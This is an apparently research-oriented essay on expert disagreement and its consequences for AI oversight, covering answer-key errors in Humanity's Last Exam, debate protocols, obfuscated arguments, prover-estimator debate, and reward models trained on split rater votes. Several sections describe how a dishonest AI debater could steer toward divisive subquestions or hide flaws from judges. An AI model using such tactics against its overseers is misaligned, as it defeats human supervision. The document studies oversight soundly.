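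In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. Independent experts and one of FutureHouse's agents checked the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

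How the organizers selected questions helps explain why so many answers were doubtful. They accepted a question for human review only if leading AI models failed it, and models are very likely to fail a question when the answer key is wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer in the key and no model matched it, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the ones that reached reviewers. This procedure concentrated disputed questions, whereas fact-checkers probably filter out many of the claims they would dispute when they choose what to check.

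Human review could not reliably catch these errors. Reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes per question.

The organizers had run their own audits before the release. Students from leading US universities worked through 200 questions in full, and the organizers, auditors and question authors discussed each suspected error until they reached consensus. After removing or revising the kinds of question that had caused problems, the organizers repeated the process on another 200 and estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. This is the rate at which experts disputed the answer key, not the rate at which two physicians disagree. The consensus process may have lowered it, since question authors had an interest in defending their answers.

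After FutureHouse's audit, a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's figure, when the organizers counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to. They argue that a single reviewer is too few, because in several cases one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

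They gave two further reasons for the disputes. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that the literature supported outright. Other answers come from contributors' own experiments, which reviewers often cannot confirm from published work. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the promise of easily verifiable solutions, because nobody else can check an answer that only its author has evidence for, even though it may well be correct.

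Several groups have tried to repair the test. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted, and the organizers announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, rechecked all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and labeled the remaining 689 uncertain.

These counts are not an error rate, because the revisions covered faulty questions and explanations as well as wrong answers, and the uncertain group includes both questions outside the team's expertise and questions on which experts could not agree. Eight AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. The higher scores are only weak evidence that the corrections are right, because the team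 consulted AI models' answers when making the corrections.

### One dataset, 73 teams

Disputes over Humanity's Last Exam arose partly because reviewers had seen different evidence. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) removed that difference in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. Some teams found a large negative effect on support, and others found a large positive one.

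A simplified example shows how two reasonable analyses can reach opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

| | Immigrants, year 1 | Support, year 1 | Immigrants, year 2 | Support, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 60% | 8% | 58% |
| Country B | 15% | 70% | 18% | 68% |

A team that compares the countries in either year finds more support where there are more immigrants, while a team that compares each country with its own past finds that support fell as immigration rose. The first team can mistake the effect of a long tradition of generous welfare for an effect of immigration, and the second can make the same mistake with the effect of a recession that hit both countries between the surveys. Both teams' arithmetic is correct, and each can give a good reason for its choice of method.

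In the actual study, however, more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained, even after Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work. The researchers' expertise and expectations did not explain it either, according to *The replication crisis* (2022), a University of Luxembourg press release.

All the teams started from the same data, so even the unexplained share of the variation in their results must come from something they did, including any mistakes. Each team made many decisions, and the effect of one may depend on several others. With only 73 teams, there are too few examples of each combination of decisions to separate their effects.

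Immigration is politically charged, yet the researchers' expectations don't explain why their results were so far apart. This shows that experts can disagree widely about a political question without bias being the main reason, though fact-checkers could still be biased.

### Proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians can avoid most of these problems by writing a proof in a formal language that a program such as Lean can check. The program checks whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on who runs it or on a grader's standards.

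People still have to decide whether the formal statement expresses what they meant. "Every natural number is greater than zero" is true if the natural numbers start at 1, but false in Lean, where they start at 0. Mathematicians can usually settle this by stating the definition, but fact-checkers cannot ask a politician's audience to adopt a definition.

Graders have more to disagree about when a proof is in ordinary prose. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared AI graders with human experts on 1,000 attempted solutions to olympiad-style problems. Each attempt had one human grade from 0 to 7, and 6 or above counted as a pass. Three inexpensive AI models graded the same attempts with a correct solution to refer to. When a proof passed only if all three models passed it, the AI decision differed from the human one on 121 of the 1,000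 attempts.

In 45 of the 121, the AI graders passed a proof that the human had failed. In 32 of those 45, the human gave a 4 or 5, but the AI graders were instructed to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. An AI grader that considered a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 was a pass. Part of the apparent disagreement may have come from the missing grades, as with Snopes's extra categories, though the data do not show that the AI graders would have chosen 4 or 5 if they could.

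The scale cannot explain the other 76 differences, where the human passed the proof and the AI graders did not. The models could give either passing grade, and a 4 or 5 would have been a fail anyway. The scale therefore accounts for at most 32 of the 121 differences, or about a quarter.

Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the AI graders on 18. Its decisions often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Two graders who understand every line of a proof can still disagree on such a question. Each proof had only one human grade, so the study does not show how often human graders disagree with one another.

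### Which causes recur?

All four kinds of cause that explain fact-checkers' differences also appear in at least one of these cases.

| Cause | Example outside journalism |
|---|---|
| Rating scale | AI graders could not give the 4 or 5 that human graders gave |
| Meaning of the question | Health questions without enough context; exam questions that ask for the most plausible option |
| State of the evidence | A decades-old paper that one reviewer knew and others did not; unpublished experiments |
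| Standards or values | Whether a proof may cite a theorem without proving it |

Unclear meaning is the most widespread of the four. It affects health prompts and exam questions, and a version of it remains even when a computer checks every step of a proof. It probably affected the immigration study too, since "more immigration" could mean a larger foreign-born population or more arrivals in a given year, though the study's results do not show which choices mattered.

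Giving experts the same evidence does not always produce agreement. The 73 teams all had the same data and still disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Shared evidence would have resolved some of the disputes over Humanity's Last Exam, though, where a reviewer changed the outcome by finding an old paper.

The specialists in *NewsBench* disagreed mainly about how strictly to apply their guidelines. Consistent differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement among physicians, because the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation. *HealthBench* lists tolerance for risk, which is partly a matter of values, among the possible reasons for disagreement, but nobody has measured its contribution. Criteria that called for more of a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement, although the three AI models that classified the criteria agreed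 only moderately on which criteria these were.

A fifth cause of disagreement, suggested by the pathologists' second readings, is that the same expert may judge the same item differently on another day. AI graders have this problem too. When Grayzel ran one four times on the same 200 proofs, its agreement with the human grades ranged from 83% to 88%. None of the fact-checking studies described earlier had a person rate the same claim twice, so some of the disagreement attributed to differences between fact-checkers may be inconsistency within each one. That would help explain why the average scores of Allen and colleagues' two panels matched better than individual scores did. Researchers could measure this inconsistency by giving fact-checkers some of the same claims again a few months later, once they had forgotten their first verdicts.

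## What do oversight methods assume about the judge?

Research on scalable oversight relies on ground truth in two places. During training, a judge decides which answers earn a reward, so a bad judge trains the model to give bad answers. When researchers later test whether the method worked, they compare the judge's decisions with an answer key, so errors in the key hide how accurate the judge was.

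Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used both. A strong model proposed a solution, another model criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The answer key consisted of test cases for programming problems and hidden solutions to visual puzzles. They found most available benchmarks too easy or noisily labeled, so they chose these tasks, where correctness was easy to check. They leave open whether their results carry over to fuzzier subjects.

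Researchers have good reason to work this way, since they can't count a judge's mistakes without knowing the answers. But as a result, they test oversight mostly on questions where the answer is least in dispute. Bowkis and colleagues say that most of the follow-up research they propose needs a task with a known ground truth. They suggest, for example, using tasks that are easy for an expert to supervise but hard for non-experts, with the expert's evaluation as the answer key, which works if another expert would give the same evaluation.

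### The debate game

Debate has the most developed theory of any oversight method, so its assumptions about the judge are the easiest to find. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define it as a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob:

1. Both see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
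5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

Developers would train both systems to win. This should make the systems honest if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim that Irving and colleagues make but say experiments have to test in each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A full comparison would cover many other things, such as the weather and the beaches, but the judge hears only one line of argument. If both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the others, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence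 about which opening move was better.

A debate about prime numbers shows how a large question shrinks to a small one. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Ranges | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob challenges |
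|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 and 9–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–12 and 13–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–14 and 15–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15 and 16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is not prime. Sixteen numbers take four rounds of halving, and a billion would take 30. A judge who could never count the primes up to a billion could still decide the debate correctly.

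### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H can decide harder problems when the debaters can say more to it.

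| What H sees | Condition for a "yes" | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The question q | H(q) accepts | P |
| A proposed solution x | Some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP |
| A proposal x and a reply y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) accept whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| A debate of polynomial length | Alice can always answer Bob | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer.

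The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), any problem that debate can decide needs only on the order of log n queries to the transcript, where n is the size of the question. If n is a million, log n is about 20 in base 2. Supervising a debate therefore takes little work, but the outcome can depend on very few judgments.

The theorem lets us choose the judge to fit the problem, so the judge is correct by construction. In practice, a developer has to use the people available as judges. If we replace the judge, the same game between the same perfect debaters solves a different problem.

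In the congressional pay-raise case, for example, Snopes and PolitiFact accepted the same facts, so two skilled debaters would soon arrive at the question of whether an office budget has anything to do with a "pay raise". The debate would work as designed whether Snopes's editor or PolitiFact's was the judge, but the verdict would be False with the first and Mostly False with the second.

Irving and colleagues discuss several ways human judges could fall short, including belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what we already believe. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, training people to judge, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

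They also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend that position. On a disputed claim, Alice could argue that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and Bob would have to show that it does. But "nobody can know" could become the winning answer to every question. Developers would notice if debaters gave that answer constantly, but might not notice if they gave it too rarely.

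### One contested step

An invented example shows how much a single disputed subquestion can matter. Suppose an honest answer depends on three subquestions and fails if any one of them fails. After hearing both sides, 90% of qualified judges would side with the honest debater on the first subquestion, 80% on the second, and 55% on the third. The developer draws one judge at random for each debate.

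If the opponent can choose which subquestion to debate, it will choose the third, and the honest debater will win only 55% of the time. Choosing the subquestion at random would raise that to 75%, and letting the honest debater choose would raise it to 90%. So the strong agreement on the other two subquestions doesn't help against a capable opponent.

The result also depends heavily on who judges. If the developer ran the same debate twice, each time with a randomly drawn judge, the outcomes would differ 49.5% of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses. A system trained on these results would get only a faint signal in favour of honesty. It would get a clearer signal about which subquestions divide the judges, because a dishonest debater wins most often on those subquestions.

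A debater trained to win has an incentive to steer towards the most disputed claims, whereas newsroom fact-checkers can drop them. Experts could therefore disagree much more often about the claims a debate ends on than about a typical question.

The example takes the three percentages as fixed. Better arguments might raise the 55%, which is something only experiments with real judges can show.

### Predicting the split

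A later version of debate drops the assumption that all judges would give the same answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats each human judgment as random, with some probability of a "yes" that the debater has to estimate.

Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell Alice to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would see such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the developer asks a group of raters. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw, and otherwise Bob wins.

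Under this rule, the subquestion that splits judges 55 to 45 poses no risk to an honest debater, who can correctly answer "55%". Alice then continues the review as if a weighted coin flip had decided whether the study was flawed, so the excluded study would stay in the review on about a quarter of runs.

The guarantee holds only if these coin tosses don't decide the final answer too often. The whole procedure has to reach the correct conclusion more than two thirds of the time and be insensitive to small errors in the estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" can shift by at most K percentage points. The number of ratings needed to settle one objection grows with the square of K. With the constants in the published protocol, it would run into the millions even for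 K = 1, so developers would need a looser version in practice.

This approach handles disagreement better than the original game, but it does so by redefining the right answer as whatever the procedure usually produces when these raters supply the judgments. If most of them would miss a flaw, the honest debater has to predict that they'll miss it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the raters answer some questions incorrectly.

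### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even a perfect judge can't make a debate work if the honest debater can't find the error in the opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing an error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The standard illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Bob can run a quick test showing that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which, and no known method is fast enough. The halving strategy that worked for counting primes fails here because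 Bob doesn't know which half to challenge.

Honest arguments can be just as long, so the judge can't simply distrust long ones. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for physics problems, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final step to favour the honest side. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. An argument that needs 30 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, is only 74% likely to be right as a whole. At 96% per step, that falls to 29%.

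Evidence from fact-checking suggests that judges cannot come close to 99% accuracy on contested claims. Two judges who were each right 99% of the time would agree with each other at least 98% of the time, but the freelancers whom Allen and colleagues hired agreed on only 63% of articles.

Barnes and Christiano also ran into ambiguous wording. Their debaters therefore argue about which of two answers is better, so the judge never has to call a claim true or false. A debater can also question a saved copy of its opponent about what an earlier statement meant. This stops a debater from changing its meaning halfway through, but two debaters who define all their own terms could still disagree about what a politician meant, such as whom Ben Carson had in mind when he wrote "anyone".

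### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with hidden flaws by no longer requiring Bob to find them. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat these steps on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she was right about the direction of the error.

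Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will usually pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's gains small using an amount of computation comparable to hers.

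An honest Alice needs a further condition, which they call stability. Small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If almost a sixth of all the studies turned out to be badly flawed, a majority would still support the drug. They describe this argument as stable with ρ = 4, meaning that a one-point chance of error in each study can change the conclusion's probability by at most four points. By the same definition, an argument that needs every one of 100 steps to be right has ρ = 100. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the first version had defined stability.)

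The protocol rejects a correct argument if it is unstable. This is safer than accepting it, since a false argument with the same structure would look identical. Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, developers would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when judgments are fuzzy, because we should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. The medical bankruptcy dispute would probably not meet this requirement, because its conclusion changes with the meaning of a single phrase.

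In the final round of this protocol, the human judge answers yes or no. Bob's probabilities can express uncertainty, but the developer can't tell from them whether judges are unsure or disagree with each other. A probability of 55% might mean that every judge finds the evidence unclear, or that 55 judges in 100 are sure the claim is true and 45 are sure it's false. If the developer drew judges at random, Bob could earn the same reward by saying "55%" in both cases. More evidence might help if the judges are unsure, but it wouldn't help if they disagree about what the claim means.

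### Recursive reward modeling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the judge is a user who wants something done. The user trains a simple assistant by giving it feedback, and each assistant then helps the user evaluate a more capable one. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, a user might first train assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

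The method assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this may not hold for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "no" can take as much work as answering the question. They expect it to hold if the user also asks for an explanation. A fact-check that cites its sources is easier to evaluate than a one-word verdict, but readers who understand the explanation may still disagree with the verdict.

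Leike and colleagues limit their proposal to one system and one user, and explicitly set aside the question of how to combine different people's preferences. Success means acting in accordance with the user's intentions, so there is no disagreement between judges to resolve. That is reasonable when the task is writing a novel for one user. But when a chatbot answers millions of people's questions about politics, somebody has to act as the user, and that person's reading of a disputed claim becomes the standard.

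The effect of this choice could grow with each step. Suppose the user trains the first assistant to flag "critical" omissions in political statements and has a low threshold for what counts as critical. The assistant will flag many omissions, and the user will rely on those flags when evaluating the next system. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether mistakes in one assistant lead to larger mistakes in the next. They suggest that several assistants could catch one another's errors, but this won't correct a threshold that all the assistants learned from the same person.

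### Breaking a fuzzy task into parts

All these methods break a hard task into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current protocols assume a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly. They expect that some parts of fuzzy tasks will remain difficult and that experts will disagree about them. For example, experts in their own field might disagree about how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a different model is deceiving its developers. Reviewers who misjudge this relevance could reach the wrong conclusion about whether the second model is safe to release.

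They still think breaking up a task is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. The pay-raise claim supports them. Someone rating the whole claim has to deal with salaries, office budgets and the meaning of "raise" at once. When these questions are separated, the ones about salaries and budgets have documented answers, and only the meaning of "raise" is still in dispute. The disagreement remains, but a developer can now see where it is and decide what to do about it.

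It isn't clear how often fuzzy tasks divide this neatly. The experts in *NewsBench* still disagreed about claims that software had already separated out. Splitting a claim about "most states" into smaller claims wouldn't settle how many states "most" requires. Bowkis and colleagues treat it as an open question how much easier the parts are to judge.

The parts also have to be recombined. In ordinary debate this is simple, because the conclusion follows by deduction once the parts are true. It is much harder when each part is only probable and the same mistake could affect several of them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. Ten independent papers would be strong evidence, but they could all be wrong if they rest on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave.

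If each paper independently had a 30% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about 6 in a million. If they shared an assumption that had a 10% chance of being false, and a false assumption would make them all misleading, the chance would be at least 10%. Checking each paper separately would not show which of these cases applied.

Fact-checkers face the same problem when they count experts. PolitiFact cited scientists on the origin of COVID-19, and how much each one added to its case depends on whether they had reached their views independently. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing oversight protocol deals satisfactorily with this kind of correlated uncertainty.

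### When more judges help

A developer who doesn't trust one judge can ask several and take the majority's answer. The table shows how often the majority would side with the honest debater if each judge voted independently.

| Share of judges who favour the honest side | One judge | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
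| 55% | 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 30% | 30% | 8% | Nearly 0% |

Adding judges reduces random error. If people mostly know the answer but sometimes misread a document or lose concentration, their mistakes tend to cancel out. With 11 judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time.

When most judges share an error, adding more judges makes the panel more likely to reach the wrong answer and makes it look more consistent. The bottom row could describe a question on which most people have learned the same false fact. Shared error can also come from the way people think. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

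On a question with no agreed answer, a larger panel shows which view is more popular. If 55% of judges think an office budget has nothing to do with a pay raise, the majority on a panel of 101 will usually say so. A second panel would usually reach the same verdict, so the result would be more repeatable than one judge's answer. But the vote wouldn't show that the other 45% were wrong.

Asking the same judges again later can help a developer tell random error from stable differences in standards or interpretation. Repeated questioning can't detect an error the judges share, because they give the same wrong answer each time, so the developer needs evidence from outside the panel to find it.

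*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate work despite some errors that judges share. Suppose judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, say 1%, but nobody knows which. One debater, Bob, may then overrule the judge's answers, as long as his rule for doing so would affect no more than 1% of questions. The other debater, Alice, wins only if her argument still holds up, so it can't depend on a few answers that might be wrong.

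It is hard to decide which questions an error rate should cover. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters won't ask normal questions. Irving points out that they could concentrate on strange ones, most of which people would get wrong. The three-subquestion example has the same problem, except that here the judges might all agree.

A commenter on Irving's post asks how to measure the error rate without a source of true answers to compare against. One reply is to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and more time, and treat their conclusions as the reference. That should catch mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but it would not produce an error rate for the pay-raise question. A larger team would first have to decide what "pay raise" means, and until it did, there would be no right answer to compare the judge's answer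 with.

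## What happens when a model is trained or graded on disputed verdicts?

A developer who can't establish what "pay raise" means still has to put some label in the training data. If they keep every rater's vote, a reward model can reflect the split among them, but the next stage of training may teach the model to give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority was narrow. When developers grade the finished model on disputed questions, a model that was always right would still lose marks whenever the experts' labels were wrong.

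### How a reward model records a split

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that raters' choices reflect it imperfectly. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

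The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about whether Trump has won environmental awards. Sixty prefer answer A, which mentions the award and explains the land donation, and 40 prefer answer B, a flat denial. The best fit is the gap that gives A a 60% chance:

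r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A wider gap would fit the 60 votes for A better but the 40 votes for B much worse. If the developer first reduces the votes to a majority label, the data contain only "A", so a wider gap always fits better. The table shows the training loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the data.

| Score gap | Predicted share preferring A | Loss on all 100 votes | Loss on the majority label |
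|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 (lowest possible) | 0.51 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.01 | 0.01 |

The last column keeps falling as the gap grows. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that only an infinite gap would fit such a label perfectly, which makes the reward model prone to overfitting. In practice the gap stops growing because the developer ends training, penalizes extreme scores, or includes other examples that push the same parameters in the opposite direction. None of these limits reflects the 40 people who preferred B, because a vote of 51 to 49 produces the same label as a vote of 100 to 0.

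Developers rarely hire 100 raters for one pair. With one rater per pair, the reward model can still learn about the split from many similar pairs, because about 60% of them will have a label favouring the qualified answer. With a majority vote of three raters per pair, that share rises to 65% and the fitted gap to 0.61. With 101 raters, the share rises to about 98% and the gap to nearly 4. Hiring more raters but keeping only the majority label therefore makes public opinion look more one-sided than it is.

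### From a narrow majority to a fixed answer

Keeping all the votes gives the reward model the right gap, but the minority verdict can still disappear when the developer trains the chatbot to score highly. A chatbot that maximised only its score would always give answer A. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(gap/β).

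Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first. With β = 1, it ends up giving answer A 60% of the time, the same as the raters' split. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives answer A 98% of the time and the answer favored by 40% of raters only 2% of the time. Real training may stop before this point, but it shifts the chatbot's answers in the same direction.

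Whether this is bad depends on why the raters disagreed. If the 40 raters hadn't heard about the award, a chatbot that repeated their mistake in 40% of its answers would be worse than one that almost never did. If they knew about it and reasonably took "awards on environmental protection" to mean something else, the chatbot has learned to present one of two defensible readings as settled. The votes are identical in both cases, so training on them produces the same reward model.

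### Reward models on pairs that divide people

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models treat such splits. It used the individual ratings from two datasets of answers to ordinary chatbot requests: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

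Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every rater's label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where the raters agreed, the model trained on every rater's label gave its preferred answer an average probability of 67%, compared with 79% for the model trained on majority labels. The formula predicts this lower confidence. But both kinds of model favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were split as when they agreed.

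A second test measured how often a reward model's score gap was smaller for a pair that strongly divided raters than for one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 45.8% and the one trained on all votes scored 43.8%. Two larger public reward models scored 49.4% and 40.0%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were also just below 50%.

Keeping every vote did not help these models recognize new divisive pairs. This may be because a small gap can mean either that raters found the answers equally good or that they strongly preferred different ones. The models were also fairly weak, predicting individual raters' choices correctly only about two thirds of the time. Reward models that predicted a spread of ratings instead of a single score were better at spotting divisive pairs.

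Majority labels had a similar effect on a simpler task, deciding whether posts were hateful or merely offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident about the contested posts. Its extension of this finding to reward models is only a hypothesis.

AI judges can be just as decisive when they grade finished models. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and 73.1% of those on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often on the divisive pairs, at 57.3% compared with 64.6%. In a separate test on ambiguous requests, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A developer who relied on those scores would teach a model to explain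 both meanings of "pay raise" instead of asking which one the user meant.

### Disagreements about taste and about facts

Few disagreements in these datasets resemble a dispute between fact-checkers. Zhang and colleagues classified samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
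| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes concern style. Even the last row includes cases where raters agreed that an answer was wrong but disagreed about how much the error mattered. The percentages are rough, because the researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately (kappa was just under 0.6).

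Fitting a reward model involves the same arithmetic for any 60–40 split among raters, but the right way to handle the split varies. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes two roles that raters can have when they are not simply standing in for the developer. They may provide evidence, such as whether a statement is true, or they may have authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the public. A majority vote is defensible when raters provide evidence about an objective fact, since independent errors tend to cancel out. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the percentage is itself the finding, and reducing it to a yes or no loses that information.

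Coyne recommends splitting an annotation task into separate questions and handling each according to its purpose. For the awards claim, a developer could ask researchers whether Trump received an award and what it was for, and ask a representative group of readers what they took his statement to mean. Asking only which answer is better mixes these two judgments with each other and with any preference for shorter answers.

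*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreements that are closer to competing interpretations. Its example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Both dates are defensible, and a system that rewards only one teaches the model to treat the other as a mistake.

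Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants judge AI answers to 107 prompts, mostly about value-laden subjects such as religion and language. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two judges. Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner discards other answers that also have majority support.

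The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in different answers. For instance, on a prompt about speaking Malay in a private company, all three accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and office practice.

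Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A real one scores every answer, so a popular second choice could score almost as high as the most popular answer. The second choice would disappear mainly at the next stage, when the chatbot learns to produce the highest-scoring answer.

The outcome also depends on which raters the developer hires. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' labels ranked six AI models in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates that with ten models, there is an 86% chance that switching groups would change the order.

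Reward models learn from individual labels, so disputed labels could affect them even when the overall ranking is stable. Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the preferences of whichever group labeled the data, but neither Jha nor Chua and colleagues trained one to test this. Three AI judges did agree with the crowdworkers about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. That would be a problem for questions of fact if the experts are better informed, but it might be harmless for questions of style.

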